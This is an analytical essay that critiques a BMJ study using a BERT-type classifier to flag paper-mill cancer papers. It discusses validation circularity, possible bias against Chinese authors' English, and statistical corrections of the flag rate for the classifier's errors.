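A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely and share. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, began with 36 papers on one microRNA, miR-145. They found wrong sequences in 56% of the papers and misidentified cell lines in 17%, along with names that appear in no index of human cell lines. They then examined 420 papers that mention at least one of eight such names. In 235 of them, the authors treated the name as a separate cell line. Oste and colleagues found no publication describing how these lines were established. Some papers stated that genetic profiles existed for three of the lines, but the team could not find the profiles.

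Richardson (2024), in *Non-verifiable cell lines*, gives an example from this study, a 2021 paper on gastric cancer that reports experiments in cell lines called BGC-823, MGC-803, BGC-803 and BSG-823. BGC-823 and MGC-803 exist, but neither is a sound model of gastric cancer. According to the record *BGC-823* in Cellosaurus, a database of cell lines, BGC-823 derives from HeLa, a fast-growing cervical cancer line that often overruns other cultures. The record *MGC-803* describes an apparent hybrid of HeLa and, probably, a gastric cancer cell. BGC-803 and BSG-823 appear in no index or supplier's catalogue. Cellosaurus mentions BSG823 only as an occasional misspelling of BGC-823, but a misspelling can't explain why one paper reports separate experiments in both. Richardson thinks the names probably began as typing errors and then spread because paper mills check facts carelessly, but accepts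 that the cell lines could exist.

### Why the errors suggest a mill without proving one

Someone who writes up an experiment without doing it will not notice that the materials could not have worked, and many of the papers fit this description. About 85% of the wrong sequences that Park and colleagues found are primers for PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA and needs two primers that both match it. In 237 papers, one primer matched the claimed gene and the other matched a different gene. Most of the faulty pairs should have produced nothing, but the papers report plausible measurements. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the equivalent gene in another species, usually rat or mouse, an unlikely mistake for a specialist in human genes.

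Shared errors are also suspicious, because teams that never worked together could make the same mistake if they bought their data or manuscripts from the same supplier. Of the wrong sequences in the single-gene papers, 58% occur in at least two of those papers. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that a team with a retracted paper admitted outsourcing its experiments to a company, which led Byrne and Labbé to suspect that others were buying data too. But most of the papers in the check lack this kind of evidence. *Oncology Reports* published 436 of Park and colleagues' 712 papers, and about 85% of the wrong sequences in the journal's papers occur only once among them.

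Honest researchers can make the same errors. Pathmendra and colleagues list causes including faulty database entries, cut-and-paste mistakes, inexperience and copying a wrong sequence from an earlier publication. Copying could also explain some of the shared errors. Papers with more sequences are more likely to contain an error, and the *Molecular Cancer* papers from 2020 contain a median of 32 sequences. If each sequence had an independent 1% chance of being wrong (an assumed rate), about 28% of papers with 32 sequences would contain an error without any fraud (1 − 0.99³²). Pathmendra and colleagues found errors in 31 of the 74 papers they checked from that year, or 42%.

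They doubt that longer lists of sequences explain the rise in errors over time, partly because papers with more sequences did not have significantly more wrong ones. However, they tested this only among the 91 papers that already had at least one error, so they could not tell whether a longer list makes a first error more likely.

Contaminated cell lines are even weaker evidence of a mill, since a laboratory can obtain them in good faith. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles that used misidentified cells, and these did not come only from countries with a minor role in science. Weiskirchen (2026) reports in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* that the international register now has 608 entries. Reported use of a cell line that does not exist is harder to explain innocently, although a mislabelled vial might account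 for some cases. Park and colleagues accept that some of the papers with wrong sequences "almost certainly represent the results of genuine research".

### What the agreement adds

| Source study | Papers in the check | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 567 | 425 (75%) | 71% to 78% |
| Oste and colleagues | 193 | 130 (67%) | 60% to 74% |
| Pathmendra and colleagues | 113 | 75 (66%) | 57% to 74% |
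| All three | 873 | 630 (72%) | 69% to 75% |

The intervals were calculated with Wilson's formula, as in the validation tests, and are not in the BMJ article. They overlap enough that chance could explain much of the difference between the three studies.

The classifier had no access to the evidence that made these papers suspect. Sequences usually appear in the methods section or in supplementary files. *Cell line authentication* notes that cell line names seldom appear in titles, abstracts or keywords either. The agreement is therefore not circular in the way it would be if the classifier had been trained on these errors.

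Only 11 of Park and colleagues' 712 papers had been retracted when their study came out, and Byrne later reported in *Post-publication corrections in preclinical cancer research* that 95% of the uncorrected papers remained uncorrected. Although the classifier learned from retracted papers, it can evidently recognise problematic papers that have not been retracted. It also flagged two-thirds of the papers from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*, so it does not simply clear papers in prestigious journals.

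Scancar and colleagues go further and say the result shows the classifier's "ability to detect problematic papers without circular validation". It would show that if the classifier flagged these papers more often than similar papers without errors, but the team did not compare the two.

### Why the 72% is hard to interpret

Besides possibly coming from paper mills, the 873 papers resemble the training cases in country and topic. Most come from Chinese teams, and many describe the effects of genes or microRNAs on cancer cells. Country alone cannot explain the result, because the classifier flags only 36% of all Chinese cancer papers. But that figure covers every kind of cancer research, including population studies, which the classifier rarely flags. The rate for Chinese studies of genes in cell lines could be much higher.

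A calculation that is not in the article shows how much depends on this unknown rate. Let *m* be the share of the 873 papers that come from mills, and *f* the false-positive rate among genuine papers of this type. If the classifier detects the mill papers as often as it did in the external validation (87.2%), then:

0.872 × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*) = 0.722

*m* = (0.722 − *f*) / (0.872 − *f*)

| False-positive rate among genuine papers of this type | Implied share of mill papers |
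|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 13% |

The 1% rate comes from the external validation, and the others are hypothetical. If the classifier is less sensitive to these mill papers than to the validation cases, the implied shares of mill papers are higher. The 72% could therefore come from a set made up mostly of mill papers or from one that contains few.

How the source studies chose papers could also have raised the flag rate. Park and colleagues found some papers through PubMed's search for similar articles, starting mainly from papers with known errors. That search compares the words in titles and abstracts, so a text classifier might well be more likely to flag the papers it finds, whether or not they contain errors. This affects at most 82 of the 712 papers, those on miR-145 and on two chemotherapy drugs. Most of the others came from screening the journals *Gene*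 and *Oncology Reports* without search terms, but Park and colleagues chose these journals because they were known to have published such errors.

Byrne co-authored all three source studies and the BMJ article, and Byrne's hypotheses about where mills operate influenced both the choice of papers to check and the design of the classifier. Errors found by an unconnected group would make a more independent test. The shared authorship is no reason to doubt the errors, which anyone can check against public databases, and the classifier's training labels came from Retraction Watch.

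### A comparison that would make it a real test

A real test would compare papers that contain errors with error-free papers on the same cancer and the same genes or type of molecule, from the same journals, countries and years. It should also match papers by the number of sequences they list, because longer lists offer more chances for a mistake. Reviewers would need to check every sequence and cell line without knowing which papers the classifier had flagged.

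Much of this work is already done. Pathmendra and colleagues checked 334 papers in *Molecular Cancer*. Of these, 91 had wrong sequences and six had only sequences that couldn't be verified, which leaves 237. Another 21 come from *Oncogene*. Park and colleagues checked 1,709 papers from *Oncology Reports* by hand and confirmed errors in 436, which leaves 1,273. Anyone with the list of flagged papers could count the flags among the papers with errors and among those that remain.

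These groups would be large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Suppose the classifier flagged 72% of 400 papers with errors and 65% of 1,273 papers without. The 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/1,273), or about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Closer matching would shrink the groups and widen the margin.

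If the classifier flagged the two groups equally often, the 72% would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond subject and style. If it flagged far fewer of the error-free papers, paper mills would be a likely source of both the errors and the flagged text. The gap would probably understate the classifier's ability, because some error-free papers will also come from mills, which can copy correct sequences from genuine work.

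The 873 papers can also be compared more simply, with each other. Some share a wrong sequence with papers by unrelated teams or report results that their materials could not have produced, while others contain one isolated mistake. A classifier that detects mill papers should flag the first, more suspicious group more often, even after the groups are matched for subject and country. Scancar and colleagues report flag rates only by source study, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether it does.

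## Whether the classifier mistakes Chinese scientific writing for paper-mill text

The classifier learned what to flag mainly from papers with Chinese first authors, and what to clear almost entirely from papers by authors elsewhere. Of the 2,202 controls in the training collection, 101 came from Chinese institutions and 600 from Taiwan, where most people also speak Mandarin. A model trained this way could score well by detecting how Chinese researchers write English, or what they study, rather than anything specific to paper mills. It would then flag honest Chinese papers too. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signal may come from regional writing styles, terminology or research topics.

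The classifier receives only the title and abstract, not authors' names or affiliations, so nationality can affect a score only through the wording. An abstract may mention a Chinese hospital or population, or concern gastric or liver cancer, which are common in China. Authors who share a first language may also favour the same English constructions.

The first author's country is not always where the text was written, though. Scancar and colleagues cite Abalkina's study of a Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. When a mill writes the manuscript, the English comes from the mill's writers rather than the customer. If the mills behind the training cases mostly employ Chinese writers, Chinese habits of phrasing would be a real trait of mill papers and would help the classifier find them, but honest Chinese authors would have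 the same habits.

### What the missed cases show

Scancar and colleagues examined the classifier's errors to address this concern. In the two validation tests combined, it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,375 controls and missed 433 cases. Of the missed cases, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. The team argues that missing so many Chinese papers does not suggest systematic over-flagging, and says it would be concerned if any country had a disproportionate share of the false positives.

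However, the comparison should use the share of Chinese papers among the cases, because only a case can be missed. The 47% covers cases and controls together, and half of the papers are controls, which the team took mostly from outside China.

Supplementary file 4 of the article breaks the cases down by country. The main text does not, but its figures allow an estimate, which is not in the article:

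papers in both tests = 551 + 6,194 = 6,745

Chinese papers = 47% of 6,745 ≈ 3,170

cases in both tests = 276 + 3,094 = 3,370

Chinese share of cases, if every Chinese paper is a case = 3,170 / 3,370 ≈ 94%

The published 47% is rounded from a value between 46.5% and 47.5%, which puts the result between 93% and 95%. If the classifier missed Chinese and other cases equally often, about 94% of its misses would therefore be Chinese papers. The observed 90% is slightly below that. Chinese papers appear overrepresented twofold among the misses because the comparison includes the controls.

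The assumption that every Chinese paper is a case cannot be quite right, because about 13 of the internal controls should be Chinese (12.5% of the 101). The elite-journal papers in the external validation may include more, since the article does not mention excluding Chinese authors. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of Chinese controls, assuming that 90% of the 433 misses, or 390, are Chinese.

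| Chinese controls (assumed) | Chinese share of cases | Chinese cases missed | Other cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 390 of 3,170 (12%) | 43 of 200 (22%) |
| 100 | 91% | 390 of 3,070 (13%) | 43 of 300 (14%) |
| 200 | 88% | 390 of 2,970 (13%) | 43 of 400 (11%) |

The two miss rates are equal if about 135 of the controls are Chinese. That number is plausible. If half of the external controls came from the elite journals, about 8% of those papers would need to have Chinese first authors. With fewer Chinese controls, the classifier catches Chinese mill papers more often than others, as one would expect from a model trained mainly on Chinese examples. None of these scenarios produces an excess of missed Chinese papers close to the one the published comparison suggests.

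The same problem affects the other characteristics of the missed cases that the team reports. Gastric cancer accounts for 8% of the misses and 4% of the validation papers, but if nearly all the gastric cancer papers are cases, they also make up about 8% of the cases, and the classifier did not miss them unusually often. The same could be true of liver, colorectal and lung cancer. The finding for 2014 is more reliable, because papers from that year account for 12% of the misses and only 3% of the validation papers. Even if all of them were cases, they would make up no more than 6% or 7% of the cases, so the classifier did miss them unusually often.

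Even with the right comparison, the mill papers that the classifier misses are little guide to the risk for honest authors. That risk depends on its false-positive rate among genuine Chinese papers, while the misses depend on its sensitivity to Chinese mill papers. A classifier that flagged 88% of Chinese mill papers would miss the same 12% whether it flagged 1% or 40% of genuine Chinese papers.

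The validation scores can't settle the matter either, because a program that ignored the text and flagged every paper with a Chinese first author could have scored about as well. On the estimates in the table, it would have classified 97% of the 6,745 papers correctly if no controls had Chinese first authors, 94% if 100 did and 91% if 200 did. The BMJ classifier got 93% right. It clearly doesn't work this way, since it flags only 36% of Chinese cancer papers. But a model that responded to Chinese phrasing only in papers about fashionable molecules could leave most Chinese papers unflagged and still be unfair to many honest authors.

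### Which controls the classifier wrongly flagged

The low number of false positives is more relevant, but very few of the 3,375 controls could have revealed a bias against Chinese writing. Of these, 3,100 came from the external validation and were papers from Nordic institutions and elite journals. The internal validation probably included about 13 Chinese papers, all from the same elite journals. Even if the classifier flagged none of the 13, its false-positive rate for such papers could be as high as 21%, because at that rate it would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05).

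Scancar and colleagues write that 39 false positives are too few to identify general patterns, so they are also too few to show that no country is over-flagged.

The higher false-positive rate in the internal validation (12 of 275 controls, against 27 of 3,100 in the external one) gives a hint about where the errors fell, because only the internal controls included a group of Taiwanese papers. The following calculation, which is not in the article, assumes that Nordic and elite-journal controls from outside China and Taiwan produced errors at the external rate in both tests:

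Taiwanese and Chinese controls in the internal validation = 275 × 701 / 2,202 ≈ 88

other internal controls = 275 − 88 = 187

errors expected among these = 187 × 27 / 3,100 ≈ 1.6

errors left for the Taiwanese and Chinese controls = 12 − 1.6 ≈ 10

false-positive rate among them = 10 / 88 ≈ 11%

The article's rounded percentages (28% Taiwanese and 5% Chinese) give 91 papers instead of 88, but the rate is still 11%. The random split could easily have put 75 or 100 such papers in the test set, which would change the rate to about 13% or 10%. Sampling error matters more, because by Wilson's formula 10 errors among 88 papers are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 20%.

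This is a conjecture, because the main text does not give the false positives by country. If it is right, about a quarter of the 39 false positives were Taiwanese or Chinese papers, which made up less than 3% of the controls. Scancar and colleagues said such a pattern would concern them. The false-positive rate for ordinary Chinese papers could be higher still, because the Taiwanese controls were among Taiwan's most cited papers and the model had trained on about 420 others like them. It could also be lower, if Taiwanese authors write more often than most Chinese authors about subjects that paper mills favour.

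Different mixes of papers could also explain part of the gap between the tests, but hardly all of it. The Nordic papers include routine work, so the classifier may flag them more often than papers in *Cell*, and the external set may contain a smaller proportion of them. If all 12 internal errors were Nordic papers, the classifier flagged 13% of the roughly 91 Nordic papers in the internal validation. At that rate, the 27 external errors would imply only about 205 Nordic papers among the 3,100 controls, which seems too few because Nordic institutions were one of the two sources the team named.

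Some of the Taiwanese papers might also be undetected mill products, and so correctly flagged. But Taiwan has only one paper-mill retraction in the field, and the team checked PubPeer, so this is unlikely to explain ten flags out of 88. A more serious possibility is that the classifier flagged these papers for their subject. A highly cited Taiwanese study of a microRNA may resemble the training cases regardless of how its authors write English. The conjecture concerns which papers the classifier flagged, and would be compatible with either cause.

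One statement in the article counts against the conjecture that most of the internal false positives were Taiwanese. Scancar and colleagues write that they pooled the errors from the two tests because the errors had similar characteristics, and they cite supplementary file 4 as evidence. If the conjecture were right, the internal false positives should look quite different from the external ones. However, 433 of the 472 pooled errors are missed cases, so the similarity may mainly describe those. A list of the 12 internal false positives with their countries would confirm or refute the conjecture. Supplementary file 4 is more likely to contain that list than supplementary file 8, which the article presents as an extended analysis of the missed cases.

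许 (2026), *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a news report in Chinese, quotes Adam Day, founder of the British research-data company Clear Skies, on earlier findings that the BERT tool mistakes some genuine papers for fakes. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers flagged in a later analysis may well be genuine, but that with so large a sample this would not change the overall trends. A large sample does average out random errors. If the errors fall mainly on one country, though, a larger sample won't remove the bias, which would affect comparisons between countries most.

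### Bias against non-native English in other text classifiers

Most research on this kind of bias concerns programs that try to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) summarises the best-known result, published by Liang and colleagues in 2023. Seven detectors wrongly classified an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese students as AI-written, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups also differed in age and task, so the comparison alone does not isolate the effect of language. But *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that false positives fell significantly when the researchers had ChatGPT change the word choices in the Chinese students' essays to sound more native. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American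 essays increased false positives.

The usual explanation is that many detectors measure how easily a language model can guess each next word, because AI systems tend to write predictable text. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable too.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used academic manuscripts, which are closer to the BMJ classifier's material. They took 135,389 documents by non-native authors from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works, and compared each with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Both versions had the same authorship and content, so any change in score had to come from the wording. On documents written before ChatGPT appeared, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to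 7.6% (another table in the paper shows a larger drop), but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%.

MAGE is one of three detectors in the study that were trained on labelled examples, as the BMJ classifier was. The other two wrongly flagged around 90% of the documents, whether or not they had been edited. The study shows that wording alone can change how a classifier labels a research manuscript, and that the direction of the change depends on the classifier. It does not measure bias against non-native authors, since it includes no manuscripts that native speakers wrote from scratch.

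Al Ali and colleagues tested a simple word-frequency model, a fine-tuned language model similar to BERT and a commercial detector on Czech text, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of them. The word-frequency model wrongly flagged 8.7% of essays by foreign learners and 6.2% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, a difference that chance could explain. In a comparison of more advanced writers, with only 29 essays in each group, it wrongly flagged 24.1% of both.

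The researchers also found a likely reason why Czech differed from English. A limited vocabulary makes a learner's text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong, and the effect of those mistakes outweighed that of the limited vocabulary. Classifiers can therefore treat non-native writing differently, and a result for one language or detector is a poor guide to another.

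The Czech study also shows that a detector can wrongly flag human writing when the genre differs from its training text. The study's word-frequency model, trained on newspapers, magazines and books, wrongly flagged only 1% of new human-written texts from that collection. When Al Ali and colleagues gave it thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged 80% of them. The change of genre caused far more errors than the writer's first language did. The BMJ classifier is a more sophisticated, BERT-type model, but it also has to judge text that was scarce among its controls, in its case routine Chinese studies in ordinary journals.

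Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap in false positives between native and non-native authors only in texts under 300 words. Many abstracts are shorter than that. The BMJ classifier averages its sentence scores, but averaging cannot cancel the effect of a habit of phrasing that runs through the whole abstract.

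These results cannot give a false-positive rate for the BMJ classifier, which has a different task and does not need to rely on predictability. It may be more prone to bias than an AI-text detector because of how nationality and labels coincided in its training data. If 94% of its training cases were Chinese, as estimated for the validation tests, it learned from about 1,450 Chinese cases and only 71 Chinese controls. About 95% of the Chinese papers in its training data would then have been labelled as paper-mill papers. Adding the 420 Taiwanese controls lowers the figure to 75%, generously assuming that Taiwanese and mainland authors write alike. A model learns to use any feature that helps separate the labels in its training data, and features of Chinese scientific English would have separated these quite well.

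### A test on genuine Chinese papers

To settle the question, someone would need to run the classifier on a large set of Chinese cancer papers that experts have checked by hand and found genuine. The manual checks that Scancar and colleagues propose could supply such a set. The papers should come from ordinary journals and include many studies of genes and microRNAs, since these are the genuine papers most at risk of being wrongly flagged. The experts would have to examine images, sequences and cell lines, and preferably raw data, without knowing which papers the classifier had flagged. With 400 papers, a false-positive rate of around 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400)).

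The set of Chinese papers would need to be compared with equally well-checked papers from other countries, on the same subjects and from similar journals. If the classifier flagged the Chinese papers much more often, the likely cause would be language or some other national trait. If it flagged both groups often, the cause would be the subject, and honest researchers in any country who study those molecules would face the same risk of being flagged.

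The main difficulty is verifying which papers are genuine. Any flagged mill papers that the experts failed to spot would count as false positives and make the classifier look less accurate than it is. Teams that agree to share raw data may write better abstracts than most, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

Older papers allow an easier but rougher check. The first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s, so few Chinese cancer papers from the early 2000s are likely to come from one. Anyone with the list of flagged papers could calculate the share of these early papers that the classifier flags and compare it with the share for other countries in the same years. A clearly higher rate for China would be strong evidence of bias, but a low rate would be weaker evidence against it, because the training cases mostly date from 2013 to 2023, and both the subjects and the English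 of Chinese papers have changed since the early 2000s.

The team could also separate the effect of language from that of subject by repeating Park, Jeong and Kim's experiment with its own classifier. An editor would rewrite the English in abstracts by honest Chinese authors without changing the content, and the team would score both versions. If the scores consistently fell after editing, that would show that the classifier penalises the way these authors write. If the scores stayed the same, the phrasing the editor changed probably does not cause false flags, though the choice of subject still might.

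## Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

After testing the classifier, Scancar and colleagues ran it on 2,647,471 cancer research articles from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. Only 2,270 papers in this corpus had been retracted and carried Retraction Watch's paper-mill tag, so there were about 115 flagged papers for every tagged retraction.

The team downloaded more than 38 million records from PubMed in March 2025. It discarded duplicates, records from outside the 26 years, and records without a complete English abstract of normal length, which left 20.2 million. Removing reviews, clinical trials and everything else that was not an original research article left 17.4 million. The team then searched titles and abstracts for 39 terms, from "tumour" to "retinoblastoma", and kept every paper containing at least one. Matches inside longer words counted, so "sarcoma" also found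 papers on osteosarcoma. Scancar and colleagues accept that this filter lets in some papers that aren't about cancer and misses some that are.

The corpus includes the 3,853 papers the team used to train and tune the model, but they hardly affect the result. Even if the classifier flagged all 1,926 cases among them, those cases would make up only 0.7% of the flags.

The article gives a 95% interval of 9.83% to 9.90% for the flag rate. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples from the corpus with replacement and working out the flag rate in each. The usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.0987 × 0.9013/2,647,471), gives the same width, about 0.04 percentage points either way. The interval is narrow because the corpus is huge, and it covers only sampling error in the flag rate. It would be just as narrow if half the flags were wrong, so it doesn't measure what share of the papers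 come from mills.

### Which papers the classifier flagged

| Group | Flagged papers | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 of 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 of 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 of 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 of 14,618 | 15% |
| United States | 10,511 | 2% |
| Gastric cancer | 18,398 of 82,690 | 22% |
| Bone cancer | 8,458 of 39,433 | 21% |
| Liver cancer | 26,730 of 136,719 | 20% |

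A paper's country is that of its first author's institution. China accounts for 19% of the papers and 68% of the flags. Excluding China's papers leaves 83,338 flags among 2,149,799 papers, a flag rate of 3.9%.

Most cancer types have flag rates between 10% and 15%, with breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers lowest. Scancar and colleagues note that gastric and liver cancer are common in China, which may partly explain their high rates. Across the corpus, the classifier flagged 35.7% of Chinese papers and 3.9% of the others. If the same rates held for gastric cancer, 58% of the papers would have to be Chinese for the overall rate to reach 22%, according to a rough calculation not in the article. The true Chinese share is probably lower, because Japan and South Korea also publish a lot on this cancer, so country is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scancar and colleagues also note that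 gastric cancer accounts for 25% of all misidentified cell lines and liver cancer for 15%.

The classifier flagged more than 10% of papers on cancer biology, on treatment, and on diagnosis and prognosis. It flagged under 2% of those on epidemiology, health systems or survivorship. An AI tool sorted the papers into these areas and could assign a paper to more than one.

Differences between publishers are larger still. The flag rate was 67% for Verduci Editore, whose flagged papers all came from one journal, *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and 38% for Spandidos. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley each had a rate of around 10%, but they publish so many papers that together they account for 108,376 flags, or 41% of the total.

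### Correcting the flag rate for the classifier's errors

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results, which for the classifier are mill papers that it catches and genuine papers that it flags by mistake. With *p* for prevalence:

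flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine papers the classifier flags. The denominator is the share of mill papers it flags minus the false-positive rate.

Scancar and colleagues do not make this correction, so the results below are not in their article. The two validation tests give quite different answers:

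internal validation: (0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) / (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1) = 0.0551 / 0.8223 = 6.7%

external validation: (0.0987 + 0.9913 − 1) / (0.8720 + 0.9913 − 1) = 0.0900 / 0.8633 = 10.4%

These percentages correspond to about 177,000 and 276,000 mill papers. The external estimate is higher than the flag rate because, on those figures, the mill papers the classifier misses (1.3% of the corpus) outnumber the genuine papers it wrongly flags (0.8%).

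Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. With *r* for the flag rate among *N* papers, *s* for the sensitivity measured on *m* cases and *c* for the specificity measured on *k* controls:

variance of *p* = (*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *s*(1 − *s*)*p*²/*m* + *c*(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)²/*k*) / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Adding and subtracting 1.96 times the square root gives 95% intervals of 3.9% to 9.5% for the internal estimate and 10.1% to 10.8% for the external one. The internal interval is almost 80 times as wide as the published interval for the flag rate, and nearly all of the extra width comes from having only 275 controls. The worked example in Edwards and colleagues also relies on a small control group. A rapid HIV test was positive in 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, which the correction lowers to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was estimated from just 32 uninfected people,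 so the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

The internal and external intervals do not overlap, and the two estimates differ mainly because they use different controls. Neither set of controls is typical of the corpus, so the next table keeps sensitivity at 87% and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Mill papers in the corpus |
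|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | 273,000 |
| 2% | 9.3% | 245,000 |
| 4% | 7.1% | 187,000 |
| 6% | 4.8% | 126,000 |
| 8% | 2.4% | 63,000 |
| 9.87% | 0% | 0 |

Each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate lowers the estimate by a little more than one point. At a rate near 10%, genuine papers alone would account for all 261,245 flags.

If the classifier misses more mill papers than assumed, the prevalence estimate is too low. For example, if it caught only 60% of all mill papers because it missed more of those unlike the known examples, the estimate would rise to 9.9% with the internal false-positive rate and 15.2% with the external one. The flag rate cannot set a firm upper limit on prevalence, because the classifier could miss any number of papers from a mill whose output looks nothing like the training cases.

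### Why one false-positive rate cannot fit every group

The flag rates limit how high the false-positive rate can be. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of the internal controls. If it did the same to genuine American papers, it would flag at least 4.4% of American papers even if none came from a mill, but it flagged only 2%. With these numbers, the correction gives an impossible prevalence of −2.9%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result can arise when the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong, or when validation results do not carry over to the population under study.

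The false-positive rate for any group of papers can't be higher than that group's flag rate, just as the rate across the corpus can't be higher than the overall flag rate. It is therefore at most about 2% for American papers, 2% for epidemiology and 1% for papers from the early 2000s. For all papers from outside China together, it is at most 3.9%, which is still below the internal rate.

Specificity must therefore vary between groups, so the 4.4% is best understood as an average over one mix of controls. That would fit the conjecture that the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of the Taiwanese and Chinese controls and about 1% of the others.

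The American figure is reassuring for American authors in general, but it is an average, and the classifier could still wrongly flag a large share of papers in a small field. Suppose 5% of American papers were genuine studies of microRNAs and similar molecules, and the classifier wrongly flagged a quarter of them. Those papers would add only 1.25 percentage points to the American flag rate, well under the 2% ceiling.

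### How many Chinese papers the flags imply

Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group's figure with its own sensitivity and specificity when a test's errors differ between groups. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate for ordinary Chinese papers, so the table gives estimates for four assumed values. Sensitivity is 87% in each estimate, and the Chinese flag rate is 177,907 / 497,672 = 35.7%. At a false-positive rate of 11%, for example, the estimate is (0.357 − 0.11) / (0.87 − 0.11) = 32.6%, allowing for rounding.

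| False-positive rate among genuine Chinese papers | Estimated prevalence in China | Chinese mill papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.4% | 201,000 |
| 4% | 38.3% | 190,000 |
| 11% | 32.6% | 162,000 |
| 20% | 23.5% | 117,000 |

If every flagged Chinese paper were honest, the classifier's false-positive rate for Chinese papers would be 35.7%. This is about 40 times the rate in the external validation and more than three times the conjectured 11%. It would also mean that the classifier flagged honest Chinese papers at least nine times as often as honest papers from elsewhere. Some difference is possible, since Chinese cancer research may include a larger share of the molecular studies most at risk of being flagged by mistake. But even with a false-positive rate of 20%, well above anything the validation tests suggest, the correction implies that nearly one in four Chinese cancer papers came from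 a mill.

Chinese habits of phrasing can't directly explain the high flag rates in Iran, Saudi Arabia or Egypt, but subject matter or some broader feature of second-language English might. Iran's flags are easier to attribute to classifier error than China's, because a false-positive rate of 20% in Iran would account for practically all of them.

Correcting the figures for China and the rest of the world separately, then adding the results, gives an estimate for the whole corpus. Sensitivity is again 87% for both groups.

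| False-positive rate in China | Prevalence if the rate elsewhere is 1% | Prevalence if the rate elsewhere is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| 11% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 5.3% |

The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate assumed for papers from outside China, because they make up four-fifths of the total. Raising that rate by two points removes about 49,000 mill papers from the estimate, more than raising the Chinese rate from 1% to 11% does. All six estimates are well above zero, but each depends on the rates assumed, and the table cannot show which estimate is right.

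### The rise since 1999

The classifier flagged about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from the early 2020s. Biocompare's *Machine Learning Tool Exposes Paper Mill Activity in Cancer Research* reports that the share was above 16% in 2022. The annual number of flagged papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022. Prestigious journals followed the same pattern. By 2022, the classifier flagged 3,383 of 28,991 papers (12%) in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

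Some of this rise may come from the classifier. Its training cases date mostly from 2013 to 2023, and Scancar and colleagues warn that the low numbers before 2010 may reflect this rather than an absence of mill papers. The classifier does seem to miss more of the older mill papers. It missed about 52 of at most roughly 200 validation cases from 2014, which is about a quarter or more, compared with 13% of all validation cases. If it misses an even larger share of earlier mill papers, their true increase is less steep than the increase in flags.

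The training controls may also have exaggerated the trend if they were older than the cases on average. Terms that became common only recently, such as "long non-coding RNA", would then occur mostly in cases. The model could learn to associate current vocabulary with paper mills, and would become more likely to flag genuine papers as the field moved towards those subjects.

China's growing share of cancer research would also raise the flag rate. Suppose Chinese papers went from 5% to 35% of the annual total (invented figures) while the flag rates stayed at 35.7% for China and 3.9% elsewhere. The overall rate would climb from 5.5% to 15%. But China's growing share can't explain the whole rise, because the actual rate started at about 1%, lower than either group's rate. Flags must have become more common in at least one group. A table of flag rates by both country and year would separate the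 two effects.

### Why the numbers flatten after 2022

The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers have started to act against paper mills, the mills have changed their templates since AI writing tools appeared, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

Delayed listing in PubMed is the easiest explanation to check. It would lower the numbers of flagged and unflagged papers alike, so the share of papers flagged would stay about the same, unless PubMed is slower to list the journals with the most flags.

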